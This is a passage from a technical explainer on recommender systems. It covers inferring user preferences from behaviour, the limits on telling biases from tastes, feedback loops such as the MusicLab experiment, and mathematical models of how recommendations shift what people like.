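Music from the listener's own country is the most useful example. In data from 2018 and 2019, Australian artists had made 2.3 per cent of the songs in the sample but received 7.7 per cent of Australians' listening. A standard recommender trained on the same data gave Australians only 1.7 per cent Australian music, so a system that took their leaning into account would have matched their listening better. This leaning may not be a bias, though. An Australian may choose local bands out of habit or because she likes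 songs about places she knows, and her listening history would look the same either way.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for the task of inferring a person's state of mind from their behaviour, and compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew can't see what is around them, so they measure how long a sound takes to reach an object and return, then use the speed of sound to calculate the distance. If sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres per second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 metres away. If the crew didn't know the speed of sound, they could infer very little from the two seconds, and timing more echoes wouldn't help.

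Behaviour is harder to treat this way because it seems to need no interpretation. Someone who plays a video appears to want it. The authors argue that larger datasets help algorithms predict behaviour but not infer preferences, and that engineers overlook this problem because the algorithms predict well. They mean considered preferences, as in the two-system model, though they admit that nobody can measure a person's true preferences.

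Position bias is one of their few examples of a successful inversion, and most of their other cases are unsolved. For instance, people explore less than is good for them, so their histories understate how much they enjoy variety. A platform that tried to fix this by making its recommendations exactly as varied as the user's past choices would reproduce the habit. Similar problems occur outside recommendation. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and software trained on their diagnoses also learns from the ones they made when tired. As far as the authors know, the training data typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

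They also distinguish inversion from balancing several goals. An engineer who wants a short, fuel-efficient route can measure distance and fuel, and only has to decide how much each matters. A platform that wants to balance engagement against users' considered preferences can't measure those preferences directly.

### Two users with the same history

A system cannot tell biases from preferences without some assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues recount in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences if we can assume anything about how the person plans. Someone who always watches football might love it, or might hate it and be very bad at avoiding it.

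The second explanation is implausible, so the result may seem harmless. Biechy and colleagues prove a theorem that is more troubling because it concerns two users who could both plausibly exist.

Suppose the woman with back pain chooses between a stretching channel and a strength-training channel. Each video either eases her pain or doesn't, and she updates her beliefs after each one. To choose the next video, she draws a possible success rate for each channel at random from her current beliefs and picks the channel with the higher rate. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, leads her to experiment while she is unsure and to settle on one channel as she learns.

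Her perception has a fixed bias. If a video works, she notices with probability *u*. If it fails, she imagines an improvement with probability *v*. For a channel whose videos truly work a fraction *m* of the time, the success rate she perceives is

*um* + *v*(1 − *m*)

| Channel | True success rate | Perceived, with *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.3 | Perceived, with *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
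| Stretching | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.34 |
| Strength | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62 |

An unbiased woman for whom the channels really do work 34 and 62 per cent of the time would perceive successes and failures at the same rates as the biased woman in the last column. If she also starts with the same beliefs and chooses by the same rule, every possible sequence of choices is exactly as likely from her as from the biased woman. Both would probably come to favour strength training, although it is the right choice only for the unbiased woman.

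An observer who sees only the women's choices therefore can't do better than guess which woman is which, however long the observer watches. In the paper's test on 10,000 simulated histories of each type, with up to 800 choices per history, standard classification methods were right 50 per cent of the time.

The middle column is less alarming because the perceived rate equals *v* + (*u* − *v*)*m*, so the better channel still seems better as long as *u* is greater than *v*. The bias narrows the gap between the channels from 0.40 to 0.24, but a platform that followed her choices would still recommend the right one. A fixed bias reverses the order if she imagines improvements more often than she notices real ones, or if the bias differs between channels. For example, she might notice every success on the strength channel and imagine success after 70 per cent of its failures, perhaps because a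 hard workout feels as if it must help. The channel's perceived rate would then be 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82, higher than the rate for stretching in the middle column. The reasoning behind the theorem would still apply, because an unbiased woman could have these success rates too.

The theorem also assumes that the observer doesn't know how well the channels work. A platform with good medical evidence about the two kinds of exercise could notice that a user was wrong about whether one had helped her back. For entertainment there may be no such evidence, and it's less clear what the bias would mean, because many people would deny that a listener can be wrong about whether she enjoyed a song.

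### Testing a user by disappointing her

Unlike a fixed bias, confirmation bias grows with confidence, and Biechy and colleagues show how an observer could use this to detect it. The observer makes one option fail several times in a row, regardless of what its outcomes would otherwise have been. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches to another option, while a user with strong confirmation bias barely learns from them and keeps choosing the same one.

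A long enough run of failures can provably separate the two types with as small an error as the observer likes, as long as the user was confident enough in the option beforehand. In one simulated case, the proof required 260 failures to guarantee this, but 16 were enough in practice to make the two types' next choices very different. If the types were equally common, an observer could then have told them apart about 95 per cent of the time. A gentler version of the test waits for the user to pick the option and stops once an unbiased user would have learned from the failures. It took 27 rounds and exposed an unbiased user to 9.6 failures on average.

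The method depends on knowing how confident the user was at the start. An unbiased user with years of good experience would also take a while to give up, and an observer who underestimated her initial confidence could mistake her persistence for bias.

The paper also accepts that 16 failures in a row would drive customers away, and it says that nobody should fabricate outcomes. It therefore recommends testing only when people consent and the stakes are low. Even when a test finds a bias, it doesn't show how to correct it.

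They leave open whether choices alone might reveal confirmation bias, since the impossibility proof covers only fixed biases. They also leave open which interventions would reveal a fixed bias when *v* is above zero. When *v* is zero, they prove that forced failures give the observer no information about the bias. Suppose a woman never imagines an improvement but misses half the real ones, so a channel that works 80 per cent of the time seems to her to work 40 per cent of the time. She sees a forced failure as a failure, and so does an unbiased woman whose channel really works 40 per cent of the time, which means the observer can't tell them apart. Forced successes should be more informative, because the biased woman would miss half of them. All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the distortion formulas still need testing on people.

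### Asking people

The simplest way to add to the data is to ask people what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users and using the answers to learn which behaviour reflects considered preference. If people who watch crash footage late at night usually regret it, a platform could discount such viewing for similar users it hasn't surveyed. This assumes that the link between behaviour and regret is the same for surveyed and unsurveyed users.

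Platforms can also compare kinds of behaviour they already record. Clicking is fairly automatic, while reading to the end or writing a comment takes more thought, so content that gets many clicks but few complete readings may be attracting impulsive clicks. Relying on the slower behaviour should reduce the bias but won't remove it, because even a comment can be a snap reaction. To estimate what people would do without impulse, the platform has to assume how bias changes with deliberation beyond the range it can observe.

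Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders that targeted either people's actual preferences or their ideal preferences, meaning the ones they would like to have. They compared the two in an experiment with more than 6,000 participants. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more for the service.

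This is encouraging because it suggests that a platform could lose some engagement and still gain customers. But the method assumes that people's stated ideals are really theirs. Someone may ask for documentaries because she wants to watch them, or because she wants to be the sort of person who does. She may also say what she thinks the researcher wants to hear, which Agan and colleagues worry about in their own surveys. The anchoring experiments suggest asking users before showing them any predicted rating, as a precaution.

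### Watching when people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using the timing of return visits to distinguish impulse from preference. They assume that gratification from impulsive viewing can bring a user back soon afterwards but wears off quickly, while useful content has a longer-lasting effect on her likelihood of returning. If so, the two influences produce different patterns of return visits, and a platform with enough data can separate them without a survey.

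Suppose an angry political clip initially raises a user's rate of visits by 0.8 a day, and the effect fades exponentially with a time constant of a quarter of a day. The clip brings about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 extra visits in all. A bus timetable guide initially raises the rate by 0.1 a day, but with a time constant of ten days, so it brings about 0.1 × 10 = 1 extra visit. A platform would choose the clip if it counted visits over the next few hours, and the guide if it counted them over the next month.

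The authors prove that the method can recover utility if users behave as the model assumes, and they test it on synthetic data. The obvious difficulty is habit, because a person who opens an app every morning without thinking also produces long-lasting returns, which the method would count as evidence of utility. The two-system model in the previous section left out habits, so a visit in that model could at least show that the user expected some benefit. Once habits are included, a visit may not show even that.

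### Modelling the user's limitations

Researchers can also specify how a user falls short of perfect rationality and then infer what she wants or believes. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on what they remember but whose memories decay. If someone looks for her phone in three unlikely places, for example, an assistant with this model would infer that she has forgotten where she left it. In simulations of a simple maze, the method needed fewer than 100 steps to infer how forgetful a user was.

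This is consistent with Biechy and colleagues, because Zhu and colleagues give the observer much more information. Their observer knows how the maze works, sees everything the user sees, and knows what form her forgetting takes, so it only has to estimate how severe the forgetting is. A video platform can record what it showed a user, but it doesn't know how her evening would have gone otherwise, or which of many possible biases is affecting her behavior.

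Assuming the wrong bias can make an algorithm's inferences about a person's preferences worse. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that instead assumed she was short-sighted might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that she could write it again.

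Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. To escape the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network they used to imitate human planning was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the gain. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

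Language models may supply some of that knowledge, since their training text includes a great deal about why people do things. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents its system as an answer to the inversion problem. The system takes records of what someone does on a computer, groups actions that may share a motive, and infers why she did them. Twelve people let it observe them for at least four days, and judged that an assistant guided by its inferences was better at meeting their underlying needs and just as useful for the task at hand.

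In a separate evaluation, people rated the new inferences and those of an earlier system on a scale from −3 to 3. The new inferences scored much higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The approach assumes that a language model's account of someone's motives is correct. The ratings are a weak test of this assumption because people can believe a flattering or familiar story about themselves even when it is wrong.

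## How do feedback loops distort recommendations when tastes stay fixed?

A recommender system gets no response to items it doesn't show, so its data can be misleading even when users have fixed tastes and click only on things they want.

### Two equally good videos

Suppose 20 per cent of viewers would click on video A, and the same share on video B. A platform tries each video on five people, then always shows whichever has the higher click rate so far. One person clicks on A and nobody clicks on B, so A's rate is 20 per cent and B's is zero. The platform shows A to the next 1,000 people and gets about 200 clicks. A's rate will vary a little, but after one click it can never return to zero, so B never gets another viewer.

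This result is fairly likely. Each person has an 80 per cent chance of ignoring either video, so five people in a row will ignore a given video 0.8⁵ = 33 per cent of the time. The chance that this happens to exactly one of the two videos is 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 44 per cent.

If a platform underrates a video, it stops showing it. More data won't correct the error, because all the new data are about the videos it still shows. The platform soon discovers when it has overrated a video, because it shows that video more often.

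### MusicLab

A real platform's history happens only once, so we can't check whether its hits would still become hits if it started over. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running eight copies of the same music market, MusicLab.

The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. They randomly assigned everyone who saw these counts to one of eight "worlds", where the counts included only downloads from that world. Every song started with zero downloads.

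The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each person. In the second, people who saw the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average difference between two songs' shares of downloads. With 48 songs, it is 0 if all get equal shares and about 0.98 if one gets every download. In both versions, all eight worlds were more unequal than the market without counts, and inequality was greater with the ranked column than with the grid.

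Success was also harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group that saw no counts. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in that group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The ranked column made the counts more prominent, but it also put the leading songs at the top. Comparing the two versions therefore can't tell us how much of the extra inequality came from following other people and how much came from reading a list from the top. Each person took part only once, so the loop could operate without anyone's taste changing over time, although a high count might have made a song seem better while it was playing.

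In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) later reversed the songs' displayed popularity in a market with 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

### Personalised recommendations

Everyone in a MusicLab world saw the same counts. Personalised recommendations can send different people to different songs, so they might seem safer. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, tested this on simulated users whose tastes never changed.

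In their model, utility is an item's true worth to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers set in advance. The user knows about 98 per cent of it on average, and the platform knows none of it. At each step, she picks the item with the highest value of

known utility × *n*⁻⁰·⁸

where *n* is the item's place in the list. This factor is 1 for first place and about 0.28 for fifth. If the first item is worth 0.3 to her and the fifth is worth 0.9, she picks the first, because 0.9 × 0.28 is only about 0.25. The system then trains on a choice that its own ranking caused.

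Each simulated community had 100 users and gained ten new items at every step. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random order and an ideal order based on true utility. They trained the systems either once or at every step. Repeated training made users' choices more alike, with no matching gain in utility. The users who did worst also tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's.

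Chaney and colleagues conclude that growing more alike can harm some users by steering them towards worse choices. The pattern is consistent with this, but poor predictions for a user with unusual tastes could also both lower her utility and push her towards common items.

The loop can also mislead engineers who test a new recommender on old data. Suppose the new system ranks the item worth 0.9 first. In the old data, the user chose the item worth 0.3, so the test counts the better recommendation as a mistake. Such tests favour systems that resemble the one that produced the data.

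### Different hits each time

Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, asked whether personalised systems are as unpredictable as the MusicLab worlds. They simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. The chance that a user chooses a recommended item is

β + (1 − β) × fit

where fit, between 0 and 1, measures how well the item suits her, and β is the chance that she chooses it for reasons unrelated to its features. With β = 0, she chooses an item with a fit of 0.4 on 40 per cent of occasions and one with a fit of 0.1 on 10 per cent. With β = 0.4, the figures are 64 and 46 per cent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so her choices reveal less about her tastes.

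The recommender starts with data on 0.1 per cent of all user-item pairs, or about four responses per item. In each round, it recommends one item to each user and then retrains. A "greedy" version always recommends the item that the user is most likely to choose, according to the model's predictions. Another version sometimes recommends a random item instead.

After 100 rounds, the greedy version's popularity rankings matched users' true preferences less closely than the exploring version's and varied more between runs. A higher β made both problems worse. Users also chose more items overall with the exploring version, because its random recommendations gave the model a more representative sample to learn from. This gain was very small when β varied randomly between users and items.

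These simulations probably understate how long mistakes last on a real platform. Even the greedy system eventually recommends all 200 items to every simulated user, so it ends up with complete data, which a service with millions of videos never has.

### Five kinds of loop

The two videos and MusicLab involve different kinds of feedback. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the system that a decision changes.

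| Loop | What a recommendation changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the platform | People leave after poor recommendations |
| Individual | What users really like | An article changes a reader's opinion |
| Feature | The system's description of a user | Viewing time depends on what the system offered |
| Outcome | How a user responds | A song gets a click because it is at the top |
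| Model | Which responses become training data | A video that nobody sees gets no clicks |

Only the individual loop changes tastes, which the next section covers. The other loops can operate without it, and several can operate at once. The two-video example has only a model loop. Chaney and colleagues' simulation also has an outcome loop, because an item's rank affects whether the user picks it.

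Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommends a single item to anyone it predicts is more than 50 per cent likely to be interested. In the sampling simulation, people who don't get the recommendation leave, and new users are more likely to join from whichever group is larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89.

No users left the platform under the outcome loop, but the loop distorted the predictions. A recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20 per cent, and the lack of one lowered it by the same amount. The model learned to predict these clicks, but its predictions ended up overstating one group's interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and understating the other's by about 0.2.

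A loop can also remove an error. In the feature simulation, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2. The recommendations produced accurate new records of what people clicked on, and the error eventually disappeared. The model loop also reduced errors, but much more slowly for the less interested group, because the system rarely recommended the item to them and learned little about them.

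### Posts that draw more reactions

Showing a post doesn't always produce useful data, since many people scroll past without reacting. In Dai and colleagues' model from the previous section, whether a bandit algorithm favours posts that draw more reactions depends on how it waits for a reaction.

The study covers three rules for showing posts. The first repeats a post until somebody reacts. The second shows every post a fixed number of times, enough to make at least one reaction very likely. The third shows posts with higher reaction rates more often. The table applies the study's formulas to 10,000 rounds, with one post that draws a reaction 10 per cent of the time and another that draws one 50 per cent of the time.

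| Rule | Showings per turn at 10% | Showings per turn at 50% | Reactions per turn at 10% | Reactions per turn at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat until a reaction | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed number | 277 | 277 | 28 | 139 |
| More for higher rates | 304 | 415 | 30 | 208 |

A "turn" here means one time the underlying algorithm selects the post. If people react more often to posts that make them angry, the first rule shows such posts less and the last shows them more, even when they are no better or worse than other posts. The fixed rule gives both posts the same exposure, but the provocative one still gets five times as many reactions. Creators who judge their success by reactions would have a reason to provoke people.

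All three rules do well on average utility, so a platform that measured only this might not notice the difference. But the proofs show what can happen, not what any particular platform does. For example, the rule that favours high reaction rates requires the platform to know those rates in advance.

### More variety for each, less for all

Some studies find that recommender systems increase the variety of what each person consumes but reduce variety across all users. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, although the two findings are compatible. Suppose 20 people each play two obscure artists, and no two people share an artist. A recommender then introduces them all to the same two stars, and each person divides their listening equally among their four artists. Each person's range has doubled, but two artists now get half of all plays.

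Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, re-examined the paradox in simulations based on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommender algorithms over two simulated years, retraining them monthly. They also varied the adoption rate, the share of choices that users make from recommendations rather than on their own.

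At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had more varied listening. The effect on individual Amazon shoppers was mild, but purchases across the whole shop usually became more concentrated. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. With the same algorithm, raising the adoption rate from 20 to 80 per cent increased coffee purchases by 36 per cent and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86 per cent. The Last.fm totals changed much less.

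When the researchers followed users over the two years, however, individual variety fell throughout at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the paradox largely comes from comparing different adoption rates at a single moment, and that the apparent gain in individual variety is illusory.

That conclusion seems too strong. The adoption rates they tested included zero, so variety also fell among simulated users who ignored the recommendations. Those users chose from lists made up of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent items they had often chosen before and only 20 per cent unfamiliar ones, which could narrow their choices without a recommender. Recommendations could still make people's choices more varied than they would otherwise have been, even while everyone's choices were narrowing. (Tastes weren't strictly fixed either, because the model updated users'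 own choice rules every month.)

The measure of variety is also a problem because it records how evenly someone divides her plays among the artists she has played, and ignores how many artists there are. Someone who plays two artists equally gets a better score than someone who plays 20 but has a favourite. Scores can also fall without any change in habits. A listener who has played five artists once each gets a perfect score, but after a year her favourite may have 100 plays and the others 20 each. Barlacchi and colleagues themselves attribute one algorithm's apparent gain in variety on Last.fm to people spreading their plays differently among familiar artists.

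### Correcting for exposure

Exploration is the most direct remedy. In the two-video example, the platform could show B to one viewer in twenty. Of the next 1,000 people, 50 would see B and about ten would click, which would bring its recorded click rate to 10/55, or about 18 per cent. B would then have a fair chance of overtaking A.

Showing B 50 times loses the platform few clicks if B is good. If only 5 per cent of people would click on it, the platform would lose about 7.5 clicks. The total loss can still be large, since giving 50 viewers to each of a million new videos takes 50 million showings. Burghardt and Lerman also warn that random recommendations could include poor or harmful material, and suggest choosing them from a screened set. Exploration also cannot gather data from people who have already left the platform.

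Reweighting by exposure uses data the platform already has. It divides each video's clicks by the share of people who looked at it, as in the earlier correction for position bias.

This method can't recover anything about a video that nobody saw, and it is unreliable when few people did. If only ten people out of 1,000 look at B, one extra click among them raises its estimated click rate by ten percentage points. The platform can limit the weights to make the estimates steadier, but this brings back some of the bias.

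The platform also needs to decide which influences to remove. In many rating systems, people choose what to watch and then rate it, so researchers try to correct for the choice. Chaney and colleagues point out that a system predicting the choice itself needs to learn the user's own selectivity, so it should remove only the platform's influence on the choice.

Exposure can stay unfair even when estimates improve. If people click on one song 21 per cent of the time and on another 20 per cent, a strict ranking puts the first song on top every time. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) therefore proposes managing how exposure is divided as well as exploring when the system is uncertain. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) describes systems that counter popularity directly, by reordering finished lists or penalising biased scores during training. These methods can overcorrect, because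 popularity still partly reflects quality, as the best songs in MusicLab showed.

These corrections estimate what people would click on if every item had the same chance of being seen. None of them removes user bias, because the gardener who slows down for car crashes would also do so in a random feed.

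## What happens when recommendations change what people like?

In the models of the previous section, a system estimated its users' tastes incorrectly because its own recommendations had skewed its data. If recommendations also change what people like, an incorrect estimate can become correct. A listener who is recommended country music by mistake may come to like it, and her later choices will seem to show that the estimate was right from the start.

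A change in what a person likes is called a preference shift. It may be welcome, since people often thank friends for introducing them to a band. Whether a given shift is harmful depends on which of the person's preferences should count. The models below address the prior question of where tastes end up. Most of the systems in them are designed as if tastes were fixed and aren't meant to change them, although some systems can benefit from doing so.

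### When interest runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in each item as a number μ, positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. They measure how far her interests have moved since the start by

distance = √[(change in interest in item 1)² + (change in interest in item 2)² + …]

Her interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later shrinks. They are strongly degenerate if, for any limit, the distance eventually exceeds it and stays above it.

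This lets Jiang and colleagues separate two ideas that people often confuse. They call it an echo chamber when a user's liking or dislike of something grows through repeated exposure, and a filter bubble when the system only shows her a limited selection. A radio station that plays the same ten songs creates a filter bubble even if its listeners' tastes never change. Someone who plays one record every night may come to adore it, which would be an echo chamber without a recommender. Other writers use the terms differently. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) quotes a definition in which an echo chamber is a social structure that excludes and discredits outside voices, whereas Jiang and colleagues' definition requires only one person and one item.

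To study the echo chamber alone, they let the system show a single item for ever. In the simplest case, each showing changes interest by

new μ = (1 + *k*)μ + *b*

If *b* = 0 and interest starts at 1, a *k* of 0.1 raises interest to 2.6 after ten showings and nearly 14,000 after a hundred. A *k* of −0.1 lowers it to 0.35 after ten and close to zero after a hundred. Whether interest grows or fades depends on whether liking something makes a person like it more, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

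The paper proves that when chance also plays a part, weak degeneracy occurs if interest above some level always has some chance of rising and interest below that level always has some chance of falling. Even an interest that nearly always drifts back to normal can meet this condition, because a long enough run of rises will eventually happen if there is no time limit. Strong degeneracy, which is more worrying, has a stricter condition. It requires interest at the extremes to move further out each time by at least some fixed amount on average.

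Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and 100 items, of which the system showed five at a time. Clicking an item changed her interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it changed her interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. A system given her exact interests, which always showed the five items she liked most, changed her interests faster than two bandit algorithms that had to learn them. Random recommendations changed them most slowly, so better prediction made the problem worse. Adding a little random noise to the accurate system's rankings sped up the change further, because the system then showed some items that reinforced interest faster. A lot of noise slowed the change down.

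The paper states that interest in every simulated item tends to infinity, which can't be right. The researchers randomly drew the change in interest per click from a range centred on zero, so for about half the items a click lowered interest, and interest in those items tends back towards zero.

The best remedy they found was to keep exploring while adding new items at a steady rate, so that no item appears too often. With the accurate system, which didn't explore, adding new items slowed the growth of extreme interests but didn't stop it.

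### Drawn towards the item, or further the same way

Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, so a growing interest in one crash video has no effect on interest in another. Other models describe a user's taste and each item with lists of numbers, as X's retrieval system does. They calculate the match between user and item by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. If the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, the match ranges from −1 (the user hates the item) to 1 (a perfect match).

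Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, assume that taste moves towards whatever the system shows:

new taste = taste + *h* × (item − taste)

Here *h* is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1. With *h* = 0.2, each showing closes a fifth of the gap. In the model, *h* shrinks over time because people's early experiences tend to shape their tastes most.

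Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule called biased assimilation, which comes from research on political opinion. People who already lean towards an item move closer to it, and people who lean away move further off:

new taste = taste + *h* × match × item, rescaled to length 1

Suppose a user's match with an item is 0.2 and *h* is 0.5. The part of her taste that points towards the item grows from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the rest stays at 0.98. Rescaling divides both by about 1.02, so her match becomes 0.29. The table repeats both calculations for one person who mildly likes the item and one who mildly dislikes it, with *h* fixed at 0.2 for exposure and 0.5 for biased assimilation.

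| Times shown | Exposure, starting at 0.2 | Exposure, starting at −0.2 | Biased assimilation, starting at 0.2 | Biased assimilation, starting at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

When a person starts with a mild liking for the content, her preferences change in much the same way under both rules, so a platform that observed only her could hardly tell which rule applied. After ten showings, someone who starts with a mild dislike becomes a fan under one rule but comes to dislike the content intensely under the other.

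Taste stays bounded under both rules. Exposure keeps it within the range of the items on offer, and biased assimilation keeps the taste vector's length at 1. These models can still produce a loss of variety.

Under biased assimilation, a recommender can please a user simply by finding something she likes slightly and showing it to her repeatedly until she loves it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect recommendations then stays below a fixed amount, however long she uses the service, which makes the recommender excellent by the usual measure. But if it gives each user the item nearest to her tastes from a catalogue of ten, the population ends up with at most ten distinct tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse, and distinguish it from polarisation, in which a whole population splits between two poles.

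They therefore consider a system that tries to keep the user's taste from changing. Always showing the item closest to that taste fails, because the taste gradually moves toward the item. Showing a random mix of items can work. If taste is a direction, with one item 30 degrees to its left and another 30 degrees to its right, the sideways pulls cancel when the system shows each item half the time. If one item were 20 degrees away and the other 40, the system would have to show the nearer one about 60 per cent of the time.

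The method needs items close enough to the user's taste on either side. If two items on opposite sides were each more than 45 degrees away, an equal mix would no longer keep her taste in the middle. Her sensitivity must also fade over time, or each item will keep shifting her taste. The method also requires knowledge of her original taste, which the system can get only by showing her items that change her taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the system can still infer her original taste from her reactions.

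### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, tie the user's taste to the system's own scores. The system gives an item a score *s* and predicts that she will like it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Her actual chance of liking it is

actual chance = predicted chance + *g* × room × *r*(*s*), where *r*(*s*) = 2.33 × *s* × e^(−*s*²)

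Her sensitivity, *g*, is between 0 and 1. "Room" is the distance left before the chance reaches 1, or 0 if the score is negative. The function *r* makes the push strongest for mild opinions and weak for firm ones.

If *g* = 0.5 and an item has a score of 0.7, the system predicts that she'll like it 67 per cent of the time, but she actually likes it 83 per cent of the time. The system then raises the score, but by then her liking has risen further. The same thing happens downwards for an item with a score of −0.7, which the system predicts she'll like 33 per cent of the time and she actually likes 17 per cent of the time.

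Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this chase could stop only if the user were completely indifferent to everything, and that the slightest preference moves her away from that point. As long as the items differ enough from one another, the system's estimate of the overall strength of her preferences grows at every step, but the proof doesn't show that it grows fast. At a score of 2, her actual chance of liking the item is only half a percentage point above the predicted 88 per cent, so the chase becomes very slow once her opinions are firm.

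More strangely, the rule gives the user no taste apart from the system's estimate. If the system mistakenly scores gardening below zero for a keen gardener, the equation makes him dislike gardening. The paper justifies this by supposing that no balance could exist if users' behaviour were unconnected to the system. But the rule also excludes users whose behaviour shows that the system's estimate is wrong.

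They also simulated a catalogue in which 1 per cent of the 100,000 items resembled content that breaks a platform's rules. For a user with some initial leaning towards such items, their share of recommendations kept rising, even when the researchers cut the number of these items to a tenth. Acceptable items that resembled the problematic ones led the user towards them. In other simulations, the starting tastes came from real ratings of films and songs by the 50 busiest raters in each dataset, but the drift in tastes was still an assumption.

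The paper also reports an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. The researchers used a classifier to identify borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow, and chose people for whom it made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw, on average over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the system cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, while a control group of the same size kept its usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the first group saw less of this material than the control group, by a growing margin, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

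The paper concludes that echo chambers can make for a bad experience and that reducing them can help. The experiment shows that these users engaged more when the system showed them fewer borderline videos, but not that their tastes had changed before or during the experiment. If repeated exposure had taught them to love these videos, seeing fewer ought to have reduced their engagement, at least at first. A simpler explanation is that the system had overestimated a fixed and fairly mild interest, which Jiang and colleagues would call a filter bubble without an echo chamber. The paper also notes that people may object to such videos after seeing them repeatedly. To test for drift, researchers could restore the original scores for everyone and see whether the two groups now chose differently.

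### Exploration and long-run taste

Exploration helps a recommender system learn what users like. The main result of Lankireddy and colleagues is that when users' tastes depend on what they are shown, exploration also helps determine what those tastes become.

The system is a bandit algorithm built on the false assumption that tastes are fixed. It estimates the user's taste from her past responses and shows each item with a probability proportional to e^(*a* × estimated match). At *a* = 0, it shows every item with equal probability. As *a* grows, it explores less and shows the item with the highest estimated match more often.

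In the long run, the user's taste settles at the average of all the items, weighted by how often she sees them. But how often she sees them depends on her taste. A simple case shows what follows. Imagine only two kinds of political video, left-wing at −1 and right-wing at 1, and a user whose taste *y* lies somewhere between. Her taste can settle only where

*y* = (e^(*ay*) − e^(−*ay*)) / (e^(*ay*) + e^(−*ay*))

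| *a* | Where taste settles | Share of videos from the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.86 or 0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | −0.96 or 0.96 | 98% |

Up to *a* = 1, everyone drifts to the centre, including people who started as committed partisans. Above 1, a slight lean in either direction grows until the user sees little from the other side. Someone exactly neutral could stay neutral, but any nudge would start the same drift. A small change in this one engineering setting can therefore make a population divide instead of converge.

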